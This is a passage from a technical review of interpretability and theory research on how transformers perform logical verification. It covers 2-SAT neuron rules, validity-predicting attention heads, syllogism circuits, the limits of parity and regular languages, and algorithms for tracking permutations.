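cₙ + Σₕ ( Σₖ wₕₖ uₙₕₖ Nₖ ) / ( Σₖ wₕₖ Nₖ )

where cₙ is a constant, Nₖ is the number of times clause k occurs, wₕₖ is the relative weight that head h gives it, and uₙₕₖ is its effect on the neuron through that head. Each head thus contributes a weighted average over the clauses. To test the assignment "A and B both true", let cₙ be positive, let every clause that is false under this assignment have a strongly negative effect, and let all other clauses have none. The neuron is then active only if the formula contains no false clause. In formula 2 above, the third clause would switch it off.

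This construction shows that one neuron is enough, but the trained neurons behave less consistently. Several respond to more than one assignment, and some become less active when another assignment also satisfies the formula. Palumbo and colleagues also found that every neuron that usually responds to a given assignment fails to activate sufficiently on at least one formula that the assignment satisfies.

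Of the five mechanisms, pooling is the one that the 2-SAT model's second step most resembles. The heads at the colon take a weighted average of all the clauses at once, and testing comes afterwards. Local checks can't work here because each clause would have to pass or fail at its own position, and a clause is true under some assignments and false under others. The order of steps also differs from that of the bracket classifier, which pools first and then tests at every position. Only the parsing in the 2-SAT model is piecewise. The values that decide the verdict belong to candidate solutions, and each value depends on the whole formula.

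The procedure covers every possible formula over five variables, but the number of assignments to test doubles with each additional variable and exceeds a million at twenty. Programs that solve large 2-SAT problems avoid this by reading "not A or B" as "if A, then B" and following chains of such implications until they find a contradiction. Palumbo and colleagues extracted a brute-force solution from the model, which is feasible for formulas this small. They did not need implication chains to explain the model.

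### Four tests for an explanation

Palumbo and colleagues wrote their explanation as a short three-stage program. The first stage lists the clauses, the second computes a true or false value for each of the 34 neurons, and the third outputs "satisfiable" if any value is true. They then proposed four conditions, which they call axioms, that such a program should meet to count as an explanation of the network.

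Checking the conditions requires two translations. One turns the network's activations into the program's symbols, as a probe does, and the other turns symbols back into activations. In plain words, the conditions are:

- *Prefix equivalence.* Run the program and the network from the start to the same stage. Their intermediate results should match.
- *Component equivalence.* Give one stage of the program the network's own intermediate result as its input. Its output should match the network's next result.
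- *Prefix replaceability.* Replace everything in the network up to some stage with the program's results. The verdict should stay the same.
- *Component replaceability.* Replace only one stage of the network. The verdict should again stay the same.

The first two conditions compare internal states directly, which causal scrubbing does not do. No real network will meet any of the conditions on every input, so the researchers measured how often each one failed. They tried two versions of the neuron rules. In the simple version, a neuron fires if any assignment on its list satisfies the formula. In the detailed version, obtained by fitting small decision trees, other assignments can keep it from firing. Where the versions differ, the table gives the simple rules first.

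| Condition | Clauses | Neurons | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | 0.004% | 30.9% / 18.2% | 0.29% / 1.28% |
| Component equivalence | 0.004% | 30.9% / 18.2% | 0.43% |
| Prefix replaceability | 4.2% | 0.29% / 1.28% | 0.29% / 1.28% |
| Component replaceability | 4.2% | 0.29% / 1.28% | 0.43% |

These figures are upper confidence limits on the failure rate, so the 0.004% for clauses means the test set had no mismatches. The match ignores the order of the two literals. If order counts, up to 85% of formulas have at least one mismatched clause. This supports the parsing account, because "A or B" and "B or A" are logically the same clause, and the second block treats them almost identically. But the account is slightly incomplete, since replacing the first block with standard clause vectors changed up to 4.2% of the verdicts.

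The evidence for the second block is weaker than the last column suggests. Together, the simple rules cover all 32 assignments, so the program that uses them is always right and disagrees with the network only where the network is wrong. Any other correct method for 2-SAT would agree with the network just as often. The neuron figures are more informative. The simple rules get at least one of the 34 neuron values wrong for about 31% of formulas. The detailed rules reduce this to 18% but give worse verdicts. One likely reason is that, as published, they leave at least one assignment uncovered, so they reject formulas that only an uncovered assignment satisfies.

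The third stage is also only roughly an "or". The researchers counted a neuron as active if its output was above 0.5, but set active neurons to 2 when they inserted the program's results into the network. Without this amplification, 13.5% of verdicts changed with the simple rules and 24.9% with the detailed ones. In the real network, several moderately active neurons probably add up to a verdict that none of them could produce alone.

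Testing prefixes as well as single stages matters because errors can build up. To show this, Palumbo and colleagues replaced 1% of the clauses in the program's first stage with random ones. The component scores for the later stages stayed the same, since each stage still received correct input from the network, but the prefix error for the verdict rose from 1.28% to 3.15%.

The conditions leave some room for judgement. The translations need to be simple, for the same reason that probes do. The result also depends on what counts as a match. The researchers applied the conditions to an existing explanation of a network that adds numbers and keeps the remainder after division by 113. The middle stage matched perfectly when they treated states with the same downstream effects as equal, but never matched when they compared values rounded to one decimal place.

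### Attention heads that predict validity

Arguments in ordinary language resemble 2-SAT in that a conclusion follows from its premises jointly. The evidence about them is less complete and comes mostly from pretrained models. In *Quantifying Logical Consistency in Transformers via Query-Key Alignment*, Tulchinskii, Voznyuk and colleagues (2025) looked for attention heads that separate valid from invalid inferences. Many of their test questions use invented words, so that knowledge of the world doesn't help. For example, if Polly is an impus, impuses are shumpuses, shumpuses are numpuses, numpuses are zumpuses, and no zumpus is opaque, then the statement "Polly is opaque" is false.

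For each head, the researchers calculated

S(a) = qₐ · kₛ

where qₐ is the head's query vector at the answer token a ("true" or "false") and kₛ is its key vector at the end of the statement. The head's prediction is the answer with the higher score. They chose the best head on 600 questions and tested it on others, comparing it with the answer to which the model itself gave the higher probability.

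Tulchinskii and colleagues did this for models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters and report that the selected heads predicted validity up to 14% better than the models' own probabilities. Their detailed results vary more than this figure suggests:

| Model | Inference | Best head | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | One step | 88.9% | 67.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | One step | 98.2% | 98.7% |
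| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Five steps | 84.2% | 63.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B base | Five steps | 68.5% | 72.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | Five steps, several rules | 86.3% | 82.5% |

The gap is often largest where the model performs poorly, which suggests that some models contain information about validity that they don't use in their answers. But a good score does not show that a head computes validity. The head computes the key at the end of the statement from the residual stream there, and earlier layers may already have determined whether the statement is valid. In that case the score works like a probe, detecting a result that other components produced.

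A further problem with treating the score as part of the mechanism is that a causal model chooses its answer at the position before the answer token, so a query from the answer token comes too late to influence that choice. The same head might do related work at earlier positions, but the score doesn't measure it. The score also leaves out the value vectors, which determine what a head writes from the tokens it attends to.

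The heads also transfer unevenly to other sets of questions. One head in Qwen2.5-1.5B was right on 71% to 80% of questions in one new dataset, but on only 24% of the one-step questions in another, where guessing would give 50%. The score was still informative there, but with the opposite sign. A head that measured validity in general should not reverse when the format and subject matter change.

Ablation gives only weak support for a causal role. In Llama 3.1 8B, zeroing the ten best heads lowered accuracy on one-step inferences from 86.3% to 81.4%, while zeroing ten random heads lowered it to 84.7% on average. On three-step inferences, zeroing the ten best heads raised accuracy from 66.1% to 70.6%. The two published tables of these results also differ in places. With the twenty best heads removed, one-step accuracy is 79.1% in one table and 82.1% in the other. Tulchinskii and colleagues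 say that other parts of the model may contribute to the reasoning. None of this evidence identifies a partial result, such as "Polly is a numpus", so the head scores cannot distinguish between the five mechanisms.

### Circuits for rules and syllogisms

A *circuit* is a set of components that together account for a behaviour, and the paths that carry information between them. Circuit studies of logic come closer to identifying a mechanism, but in the main ones models complete an argument rather than judge whether it is valid.

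*A Implies B* (2024) examined how Mistral-7B and two Gemma models answer logic questions. In one such question, the rules are "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", the facts are that A is true, B is false and D is true, and the model must determine the truth value of C. After a few worked examples, the models write a short proof that begins "A is true". The study focused on how a model chooses the first token, A, because that choice already depends on finding the right rule and fact.

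In Gemma-2-9B they found four groups of attention heads that act in sequence:

1. Rule-locating heads find the rule about C and bring information about it to the position where the question mentions C.
2. Mover heads carry this information to the position where the answer begins.
3. Fact-processing heads attend to the relevant fact.
4. Decision heads attend to the variable that the answer should name.

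The researchers then changed the question from C to E, which makes D the correct first token. They kept the activations of 13 heads from the original question and replaced those of all other heads with activations from the altered question. This preserved 94% of the model's preference for A over D. The preference disappeared or reversed when the researchers left the rule-locating, mover or decision heads out of this set, and fell to 17% when they left out the fact-processing heads.

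This is good causal evidence for a piecewise process. The steps fit pooling in the form of retrieval, since each group fetches a few items from earlier positions. The researchers also call the reasoning "lazy", meaning that most of the work starts only once the model has read the question. The main experiment is a poor test of that claim because its two prompts are identical up to the question, so anything a causal model had computed by then is the same in both and cannot show up in the comparison. A second experiment, which swapped the facts, again singled out the fact-processing heads, giving the claim some independent support.

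*A Implies B* reports that small three-layer transformers trained on the same puzzles separated the steps less than the pretrained models did, and a linear probe could read a partial answer after the second layer. The small models still reached nearly perfect accuracy, while the pretrained models got only 70% to 86% of the proofs right. Separating the steps more clearly therefore doesn't guarantee better reasoning, and a circuit found in a small trained model may be a poor guide to how a pretrained one works.

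Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, gave GPT-2 Medium the unfinished syllogism "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" and measured how much higher it scored C than B. Early heads raise the score of the wrong answer, B, because B follows "A are" in the first premise. Other heads detect that B occurs in both premises, and a head in layer 11 then suppresses it. Later heads carry the remaining candidate, C, to the end of the text.

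The circuit corrects an initial copying error. It combines pooling with something close to surface comparison, because the suppression depends on B appearing twice and not on any representation of what "all" means. If suppressing the repeated term were the whole mechanism, the model might also complete "All A are B. All C are B. Therefore, all A are" with C, which doesn't follow. Kim and colleagues tested the circuit only on valid syllogisms, in 15 forms, so their results cannot show whether it distinguishes valid arguments from invalid ones. The model reached at least 60% accuracy on only four of those forms.

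For arguments written with letters, ablation tests showed that the circuit was both necessary and sufficient. It was also necessary for arguments with real words, but when the premises were false, as in "All people are blond", it could not restore the original performance on its own. The researchers then replaced the subject of the argument, which should not affect the choice between B and C. This made no difference on average with letters, but with real words it reduced the preference for the correct answer by 0.66, measured as a difference in logits (the scores from which a model computes probabilities). The effect varied greatly between examples (standard deviation 1.27), but it suggests that associations between particular words interfere with the circuit.

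### When a believable conclusion changes the verdict

Validity depends only on an argument's form, not on whether its conclusion is true. But *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) found that people and language models both tend to call a syllogism valid if they find its conclusion believable and invalid if they do not.

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, studied actual verification by having models label 1,280 syllogisms valid or invalid. One valid syllogism with a false conclusion was "All canines are cats. All canines are dogs. Therefore, some dogs are cats." When the models answered directly, their accuracy was as follows:

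| Argument | Conclusion | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | True | 100.0% | 97.3% |
| Valid | False | 60.9% | 60.9% |
| Invalid | True | 67.5% | 90.8% |
| Invalid | False | 98.0% | 97.1% |

The researchers measured the content effect as the average of two gaps, one for valid and one for invalid arguments. The effect was (39.1 + 30.5)/2 = 34.8 percentage points for Qwen2.5-32B and 21.3 for Qwen3-14B. It shrank to 9.6 and 1.4 points, respectively, when the models wrote out their reasoning first. A model can judge whether "some dogs are cats" is true without reading the premises, so to the extent that its verdict depends on this judgement, it is not combining the premises.

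To compare how models represent validity and truth, Bertolazzi and colleagues took the average activation just before the answer "valid" and subtracted the average just before "invalid". They did the same for "true" and "false" in a separate task where the models judged single statements. The two directions were similar, with a cosine similarity between 0.53 and 0.64, where 1 would mean identical directions. Similarities with directions from two unrelated yes-or-no tasks were much lower, between −0.17 and 0.13. Adding the truth direction could change a model's answer from "invalid" to "valid". Across ten models, those with more similar validity and truth directions tended to show larger content effects.

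These interventions show that judgements of truth and validity share something that affects the verdict, but they do not show where the two become mixed. The directions come from the last position before the answer, and adding them had almost no effect in early layers and nearly full effect in late ones. In late layers the model may be preparing its next word, and "true" and "valid" are close in meaning. The overlap could therefore arise while the model processes the premises, or only when it turns a finished judgement into an answer.

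## Parity and the limits of averaging over tokens

The bracket classifier and the 2-SAT model both use attention to average over many tokens and an MLP to test the result. This works well when the test is simple. For example, to check whether half of the brackets are opening ones, the MLP only has to detect one value of the average. Parity is hard because flipping any bit changes the answer but moves a uniform average over n bits by only 1/n.

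If five of ten bits are 1s, the average is 0.5, and turning a 0 into a 1 raises it to 0.6. If 500 of 1,000 bits are 1s, the same change raises the average from 0.500 to 0.501. Either change reverses the correct verdict. As the average goes from 0 to 1, the correct verdict reverses ten times for ten bits and 1,000 times for 1,000 bits.

A sufficiently wide MLP can compute parity from the average of the bits. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (Lintilhac and Shaikh, 2026) describes a transformer in which attention computes this average and the MLP stores the correct answer for every possible value. The MLP needs 4(n + 1) hidden neurons for n bits, or 44 for ten bits and 4,004 for 1,000.

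### What a single layer can represent

A transformer that handles strings of every length has a fixed number of neurons, so it cannot keep adding entries to such a table. In *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) proved that one layer cannot compute parity in any other way either, which had been an open problem.

Their proof measures how strongly a rule depends on individual bits. For a rule f and a string x, let sₓ(f) be the number of bits in x whose flip would change the verdict. The *average sensitivity* of f is the mean of this number over all 2ⁿ strings of length n:

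as(f) = (1/2ⁿ) Σₓ sₓ(f)

Parity has the highest possible average sensitivity, n, because every flip changes the verdict on every string. Under a majority rule, which accepts a string if more than half of its bits are 1s, a flip matters only when the vote is close. With three bits, 000 and 111 have a sensitivity of 0 and the other six strings have a sensitivity of 2, so the average is 12/8 = 1.5. The gap between the two rules widens with length:

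| Rule | Average sensitivity, 10 bits | Average sensitivity, 1,000 bits |
|---|---|---|
| First bit is 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Majority of bits are 1s | about 2.5 | about 25 |
| Even number of 1s | 10 | 1,000 |

Kozachinskiy and colleagues show that the average sensitivity of a one-layer transformer grows no faster than √n times some fixed power of log n. The model's answer depends only on what attention collects at the readout position, where each number in a head's output is a ratio of two expressions that are linear in the bits. The MLP and the final choice of token can only combine and compare a fixed number of these ratios, so the answer depends on whether each of a fixed number of polynomials in the bits is positive, negative or zero. A theorem Kane proved in 2014 limits how often flipping a bit changes the sign of such a polynomial.

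Parity's average sensitivity of n eventually exceeds this limit, so no one-layer transformer computes parity at all lengths, even with unlimited numerical precision. The limit is nearly as low as it could be, because one layer can compute majority, whose average sensitivity grows like √n. A one-layer solution is still possible for strings up to some fixed length. For example, a model can pool the eight bits of 10110100 in one layer and look up the parity, since there are only nine possible counts of ones.

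### Parity in four layers

Researchers had already found two-layer transformers that compute parity, so two is the minimum, but those designs rely on features that models rarely have in practice. One needs position information that depends on the length of the whole string. Another needs hard attention, which selects positions outright instead of weighting them smoothly and does not work with gradient-based training. Kozachinskiy and colleagues avoid these requirements with a four-layer transformer that works with both causal and bidirectional attention.

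The main idea is to look the answer up. Suppose each position carries a marker, +1 if its number is even and −1 if it is odd. If a string contains s 1s and the last position attends only to position s, it retrieves the parity of s. For 10110100, which has four 1s, it would need to attend to position 4, where the marker is +1. The construction gets there as follows, provided that the string is long enough:

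1. The first layer splits the string into M interleaved strings, where M is a fixed even number. Each keeps every M-th bit, has 0s everywhere else and receives one additional 1. Each new string then contains at least one 1 but few relative to its length, which the later steps require. Because M is even, the M additional 1s leave the overall parity unchanged.
2. In the second layer, a separate head for each of these strings takes a weighted average at the last position. Each 1 has a weight of 1 and each 0 has a weight of α/n, where α is a small constant. After scaling, the result is γ = 10 / (1 + α(1/s − 1/n)), where s is now the number of 1s in that string. It lies between 5 and 10, and its exact value encodes s.
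3. The third layer magnifies this number. Attention gives position i a weight proportional to i^γ, and the position contributes the value i¹⁰. The average is close to n¹⁰(γ + 1)/(γ + 11), so it still encodes s, but on a far larger scale.
4. The fourth layer uses the magnified number to compute attention scores that are highest at position s. The lead over every other position is at least on the order of n⁶, so nearly all the attention goes there, and the head retrieves the marker. The MLP then combines the M markers, and the original string has odd parity if an odd number of them are −1.

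All the attention steps are forms of pooling. The second and third layers take weighted averages, and the fourth retrieves a single item. The construction also computes M parities as partial results, each over a different subset of the bits. M stays fixed as the string grows, whereas tree composition needs more layers.

This shows that suitable weights exist, but gives no reason to expect that training would find them. The magnification is also extreme, since i¹⁰ is 10³⁰ at position 1,000.

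### Why parity is hard to learn

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, explain the difficulty in terms of the *loss landscape*, where each setting of a model's weights is a point and the loss is the height of that point. Training moves downhill. A solution is *sharp* if small changes to its weights raise the loss steeply.

Parity requires strong amplification because one bit has little influence on an average. Most transformers can get this amplification from layer normalisation, which divides each vector by approximately the standard deviation of its entries. If the entries are almost equal, the divisor is tiny and small differences become large. Hahn and Rofin prove that a transformer needs large weights or strong amplification of this kind to compute parity, and that the requirement grows with the length of the string. They also show that small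 random changes to the weights usually destroy the amplification.

Let T(x) be the model's output on string x, with +1 and −1 as the two verdicts, and let T′(x) be its output after a random change of size ε to the weights. Sharpness is then the average of

(T′(x) − T(x))²

over strings and random changes. The theorem says that for any fixed model, however small ε is, sharpness on sufficiently long strings is at least about as(f)/n, minus a term that shrinks exponentially as the model's vectors get wider. For parity, as(f)/n is 1. A squared change of 1 is what would result if the altered model returned 0, halfway between the verdicts, on every string. For majority, as(f)/n approaches zero, so the theorem predicts no such problem.

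The theorem implies that even if some setting of the weights computes parity at every length, a trained model that deviates slightly from that setting should fail once the strings are long enough. It doesn't give that length, because it describes only the limit of very long strings.

Hahn and Rofin tested the connection between sensitivity and sharpness by training transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits, with ten random starting points for each rule and length. For parity, sharpness rose steadily with length. It was orders of magnitude lower for majority, the first bit and the mean of the bits, and hardly rose with length. In models learning 25-bit parity, sharpness jumped just as the loss fell to zero.

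Another experiment used random rules on ten-bit strings. Models trained on only some of the 1,024 possible strings predicted the rest using rules that were less sensitive than the true ones, and the effect was stronger with smaller training sets. So the preference for low sensitivity affects generalisation even to strings of a length seen in training.

The evidence covers bidirectional models and describes the shape of the loss landscape rather than the path training takes through it. The theorem also doesn't directly apply to the four-layer construction, which has no layer normalisation and relies on position values that grow without limit. Lintilhac and Shaikh found that solutions with a lookup table can be sharp too. In their construction, the upper bound on sharpness grows as the cube of the number of bits. The models they trained had sharpness and weight norms roughly 100 times lower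 than those of the construction, so training evidently produces different weights.

### Learning the training lengths and going beyond them

A transformer may be able to represent parity without learning it, and a model that has learned it for short strings may still fail on longer ones. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) shows that even when the number of bits stays the same, whether a model learns parity depends heavily on its training data. A GPT-style model reliably learned the parity of 16 bits from 8,000 examples shown repeatedly. When every example was new, the model failed with more than ten bits.

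The same kind of model had learned 16 bits, so with 12 it probably failed to learn a solution that it could represent. Memorisation alone does not explain the success with 16 bits, because accuracy was measured on test data and 8,000 examples cover at most about 12% of the 65,536 possible settings. More data did not always help. With 80,000 examples and 18 bits, accuracy was only 50.6% even on the training set.

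In *ALTA*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2024) looked at what happens beyond the training lengths. ALTA is a programming language with a compiler that turns programs into transformer weights. The researchers wrote three parity programs. Two use a running state and differ in whether a position finds its left neighbour by absolute number or relative offset. The third, Sum + Modulo, counts all the 1s with one attention head, and the MLP then looks up whether the count is even.

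All three programs are correct as written, but a model trained on a finite set of examples may not learn every part of them. Shaw and colleagues therefore removed the parts each program did not need for strings of up to 20 bits, then tested what remained on strings of 21 to 40 bits. They compared the results with those of transformers trained only on strings and their correct answers.

| Program or model | Longer strings, no more 1s than in training | Longer strings, more 1s than in training |
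|---|---|---|
| Running state, absolute positions | Fails | Fails |
| Running state, relative positions | Correct | Correct |
| Sum + Modulo | Correct | Fails |
| Trained transformers | Partly correct | Fail |

The trained transformers most resemble Sum + Modulo. A program that has learned an answer for each number of 1s from 0 to 20 can handle a 30-bit string with ten 1s, but has no answer for one with 25. Both strings should be equally difficult for a running state or tree composition because they have the same length. For the transformers, difficulty depends on the number of 1s, which is good evidence for some form of counting.

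This experiment gives weaker evidence about how the model counts, because it uses only the model's answers. A model might count the 1s in several stretches of the string and add the counts before looking up the result. The experiment could not distinguish this from a single attention head counting the whole string. The trained models also succeeded only partially on longer strings, so Sum + Modulo describes them imperfectly.

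Some of the transformers had enough layers to learn the relative-position version, at least for strings no longer than their number of layers. That version is also simpler by one measure, since its reduced MLP program has 7 rules, but Sum + Modulo, which has 31, needs only one layer. Shaw and colleagues conclude that in this case the trained models behaved more like the shallowest program than like the one with the fewest rules.

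### Rules that need only a finite memory

Parity is a *regular language*, a set of strings that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognise by reading each string once from left to right. Parity needs two states, "even so far" and "odd so far". Balanced brackets are regular only if their nesting depth is limited.

*Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier results on such rules. Transformers whose depth grows logarithmically with string length can represent every regular language, as tree composition would suggest. Fixed-depth transformers can represent a large class of these languages, including parity. These results do not predict which languages a trained model can handle on strings longer than those it was trained on.

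Li and Cotterell (2025), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, derived a much narrower limit for transformers with fixed numerical precision, causal attention and no position information. These transformers recognise exactly those languages whose machine never returns to a state after leaving it. "The string contains an a" meets this condition because its machine changes state at most once, at the first a. Parity fails it because its machine keeps switching between even and odd.

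The researchers trained transformers to classify strings of up to 40 symbols from 12 languages and tested them on lengths from 41 to 500. They used five random seeds and three learning rates per language. For comparison, they trained LSTMs, whose best runs reached 100% on every language. These are some of the transformer results:

| Rule | Within the predicted class? | Best run | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
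| First symbol | Yes | 100% | 99.4% |
| Last symbol | No | 64.8% | 57.3% |
| Brackets, nested at most one deep | No | 87.7% | 71.5% |
| Brackets, nested at most two deep | No | 83.4% | 64.2% |
| Parity | No | 52.1% | 50.6% |

For each of the five languages in the predicted class, at least one run reached 100%, and no run did so on any of the other seven. On parity, the best model did barely better than guessing.

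Li and Cotterell also trained a linear probe to read the machine's current state from the activations of transformers that had learned to predict the next symbol in three languages. In the two languages within the predicted class, the states formed linearly separable groups. In the third, the groups overlapped, and even a nonlinear probe could not read the state perfectly, although the model predicted up to 98.3% of symbols acceptably. The probe results therefore divided the languages in the same way as the accuracy results.

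Three languages are a small sample. As with nesting depth, reading the states with a probe does not show that the model uses them or keeps a running state.

The theorem relies on rounding, which reduces small attention weights to zero when attention spreads over too many tokens. But Li and Cotterell note that their test strings were short enough for attention to cover every earlier token without such rounding, so it cannot explain the failures. The failures probably reflect what the models learned rather than what they could represent.

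Yang and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion. They based their prediction on C-RASP, a small programming language whose programs can count the earlier positions that meet a condition and compare such counts with each other or with fixed numbers. They worked out which regular languages C-RASP can express. These include brackets with limited nesting but not parity.

Experiments on 125 languages tested the prediction, using GPT-2 models trained on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested on strings of up to 500. Models kept near-perfect accuracy on languages that C-RASP can express. On the others, accuracy fell rapidly beyond the training lengths, even with ten times as much training data. The main results come from the best settings and random seeds, so the successes may be less dependable than they look, but the failures are more convincing because even the best runs failed.

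The two studies disagree about brackets with limited nesting. Yang and colleagues point out that the earlier study included only three languages that C-RASP can express but the narrower theory excludes. The training tasks also differed, since Li and Cotterell's models gave one verdict per string, while those in the larger study had to report the machine's state after every symbol. Feedback on every prefix may make the intermediate values easier to learn, so the single-verdict results are probably better evidence about verification.

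C-RASP also has an apparent counterexample. If strings may contain at most k 1s, C-RASP can express parity by listing the even counts up to k, yet trained transformers fail to extend even this limited version to longer strings when k is 50. In *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026) try to explain this failure by proving an upper bound on the number of training strings needed, which grows exponentially with k. For the rule "more than k 1s", their bound grows only polynomially, and in their experiments transformers extended that rule much better. An upper bound does not prove that parity needs so many examples, but the contrast fits the behaviour of Sum + Modulo. Checking for more than 50 1s takes a single comparison, while parity requires the right answer for each count from 0 to 50.

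## Following a changing state: merging stretches, or gathering at the end

The machine that recognises a regular language remembers nothing about a string except its current state. It starts in a fixed state q₀, and a fixed table δ gives the next state for each combination of state and symbol:

qₜ = δ(qₜ₋₁, σₜ)

where σₜ is the t-th symbol. After the last symbol, the machine accepts the string if it is in one of its accepting states. To check a string with such a machine, called a *finite automaton*, is to follow a state and then look up a single yes or no.

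Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) point out in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that a transformer can work with how symbols change the state, instead of computing each state in turn as the equation suggests. In parity, a 1 swaps "even so far" and "odd so far", and a 0 leaves both unchanged. The stretch 11 therefore also leaves both unchanged, and a model can determine this without knowing what came before. It can combine the symbols of any stretch into one such effect, then combine the effects of neighbouring stretches, and the grouping doesn't affect the result.

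Each symbol in parity only rearranges the two states, without losing or merging any. Such a rearrangement is called a *permutation*. Li and colleagues chose permutations as their test case. Their models take a sequence of reshufflings of three or five objects and output the resulting order. Barrington proved in 1986 that any finite automaton's task can be translated into following five shuffled objects, so five objects make a general test. Liu and colleagues show that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can follow three objects through a sequence of any length, but for five the number of layers has to grow with the sequence, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

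### Four algorithms for one shuffle

Suppose three objects start in the order ABC. Action L swaps the objects in the first two places, R swaps those in the last two, and M moves the first object to the end. The eight actions L R M L R M M R turn ABC into CBA, and there are several ways to compute this result.

| | 1: L | 2: R | 3: M | 4: L | 5: R | 6: M | 7: M | 8: R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
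| Order so far | BAC | BCA | CAB | ACB | ABC | BCA | CAB | CBA |
| Merged, round 1 | | BCA | | CBA | | CBA | | BAC |
| Merged, round 2 | | | | ACB | | | | BCA |
| Merged, round 3 | | | | | | | | CBA |

The *sequential algorithm* keeps the running state described in the first section. The order after the first action needs no composition, and the algorithm fills in the rest of the first row with seven compositions, one after another. The *associative algorithm* is tree composition, and it fills in the other three rows. It also reaches the final order with seven compositions, but does them in three rounds of four, two and one.

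BCA is the actual order of the objects after action 6, whereas the CBA below it is the order that actions 5 and 6 alone would produce from ABC. The model can apply the same rearrangement to whatever order the first four actions produce.

The *parallel algorithm* uses pooling to get the order at every position within a fixed number of layers, however long the sequence. The *parity-associative algorithm* uses pooling only to get the order's parity, which is whether the order is an odd or even number of swaps away from ABC. L and R are single swaps and M is equivalent to two, so the example contains five single swaps plus an even number from M, which makes the total odd. Only three of the six possible orders (BAC, ACB and CBA) are an odd number of swaps away from ABC, and the model then determines which of the three is correct by merging stretches.

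Let aₜ be the t-th action, sₜ the order after it, and h(t, l) what position t holds after layer l. With x · y meaning "x, then y", the update rules are:

- *Sequential.* h(t, l) = aₜ until layer t − 1, where h(t, t − 1) = sₜ₋₁ · aₜ = sₜ. Later layers keep sₜ.
- *Parallel.* h(t, l) = sₜ at every position once l reaches some fixed number.
- *Associative.* h(t, l) = h(t − 2ˡ⁻¹, l − 1) · h(t, l − 1), so that position t covers the last 2ˡ actions, or all of them if there are fewer.
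- *Parity-associative.* h(t, l) has two parts. The first is the parity of sₜ, which every position gets within a few layers. The second is the rest of the information about the order, which follows the associative rule.

Li and colleagues distinguish the two algorithms with *prefix patching*. They run the model on a sequence whose first action has been changed. After a chosen layer, they overwrite positions 1 to t with the activations from the original sequence and measure how far the answer moves back toward the original. If R replaces the first L in the example, the final order becomes BAC. Under the sequential algorithm, restoring the first three positions after layer 2 brings back CBA, because position 3 already holds the order after three actions. Under the associative algorithm, the same patch has no effect, because the result for the first four actions is stored at position 4, which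 the patch doesn't reach.

| Algorithm | Shortest prefix that restores the answer | What probes should find |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | One position longer with each layer | The order at one more position with each layer |
| Parallel | The first position alone in early layers, then the whole sequence | The order and its parity at all positions after a few layers |
| Associative | Twice as long with each layer | The order at twice as many positions with each layer |
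| Parity-associative | Twice as long with each layer if both sequences end in the same parity; otherwise the whole sequence once the model has the parity | Parity at all positions after a few layers, the order as in the associative algorithm |

### Two of the four turn up in trained models

For both three and five objects, Li and colleagues generated a million sequences of 100 actions. They used 90% of the sequences to train models to report the order after every action and kept the rest for analysis. Most of the detailed results come from Pythia-160M, a pretrained language model with 160 million parameters, but the researchers also trained larger Pythia models and several sizes of GPT-2, some pretrained and some from scratch.

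The trained models fell into two groups. In one, the prefix that had to be restored grew exponentially with depth, as expected under the associative algorithm. The other group matched the parity-associative algorithm, and patching its middle layers could produce an order that was correct except for its parity. Two training runs that differed only in the order of the training examples could end up in different groups.

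Probing sorted the models into the same groups as patching. In the associative models, a linear probe could read the parity only at the final layer or not at all, while in the others it could read it from early layers on. In one analysis of the parity-associative models tracking three objects, a probe gave about a third of its probability to the correct order from around the second layer, as expected if the model had narrowed the six possible orders to three.

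The two kinds of model also differed in their attention patterns. Li and colleagues scored each head by the share of sequence lengths at which it attended significantly more to odd actions (such as L and R) than to even ones. With three objects, the two highest-scoring heads in a parity-associative model reached 90% and 86%, while no head in an associative model scored above 4%. With five objects, the highest scores were 84% in the parity-associative model and 6% in the associative one. The associative models instead had a tree-like pattern in which later layers attended to positions further and further apart. The trees had redundant and crossing branches, perhaps because several trees overlap to compute the answers at different positions.

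The errors during training also differ between the groups. Models that learned the associative algorithm improved on the order and its parity together. The others first learned to give the right parity over all 100 actions, while still confusing orders of the same parity, and then learned to tell those orders apart. Both groups improved by handling longer sequences without mistakes, rather than by making fewer mistakes at every length.

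This pattern persisted after training. Accuracy was close to perfect up to roughly the training length and then dropped steeply. In the parity-associative models, the parity stayed correct on longer sequences than the order did, which is consistent with the models computing the two separately and the order computation being more fragile. The associative models usually handled longer sequences. In a smaller experiment, Li and colleagues trained five GPT-2 models on the first 10 actions, then 25, then 50 and finally 100. All five handled 25 actions perfectly, but only the two that became associative could then handle 50 without further training.

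What a model has learned earlier affects which algorithm it adopts. Pretrained Pythia models tended towards the associative algorithm and untrained ones towards the parity-associative one, while GPT-2 models split about evenly either way. Size made little difference. Li and colleagues could also steer the outcome:

- Models that first learned to report only the parity went on to adopt the parity-associative algorithm. This worked even for pretrained Pythia models, which would otherwise have tended the other way.
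- Untrained models that first learned to predict the next symbol in artificial documents, where each of four "topics" favoured certain symbols, always adopted the associative algorithm.
- Documents of random symbols had no effect on the choice.

In these experiments, Li and colleagues classified the models by their accuracy at different lengths early in training, without repeating the full patching and probing analysis on each one.

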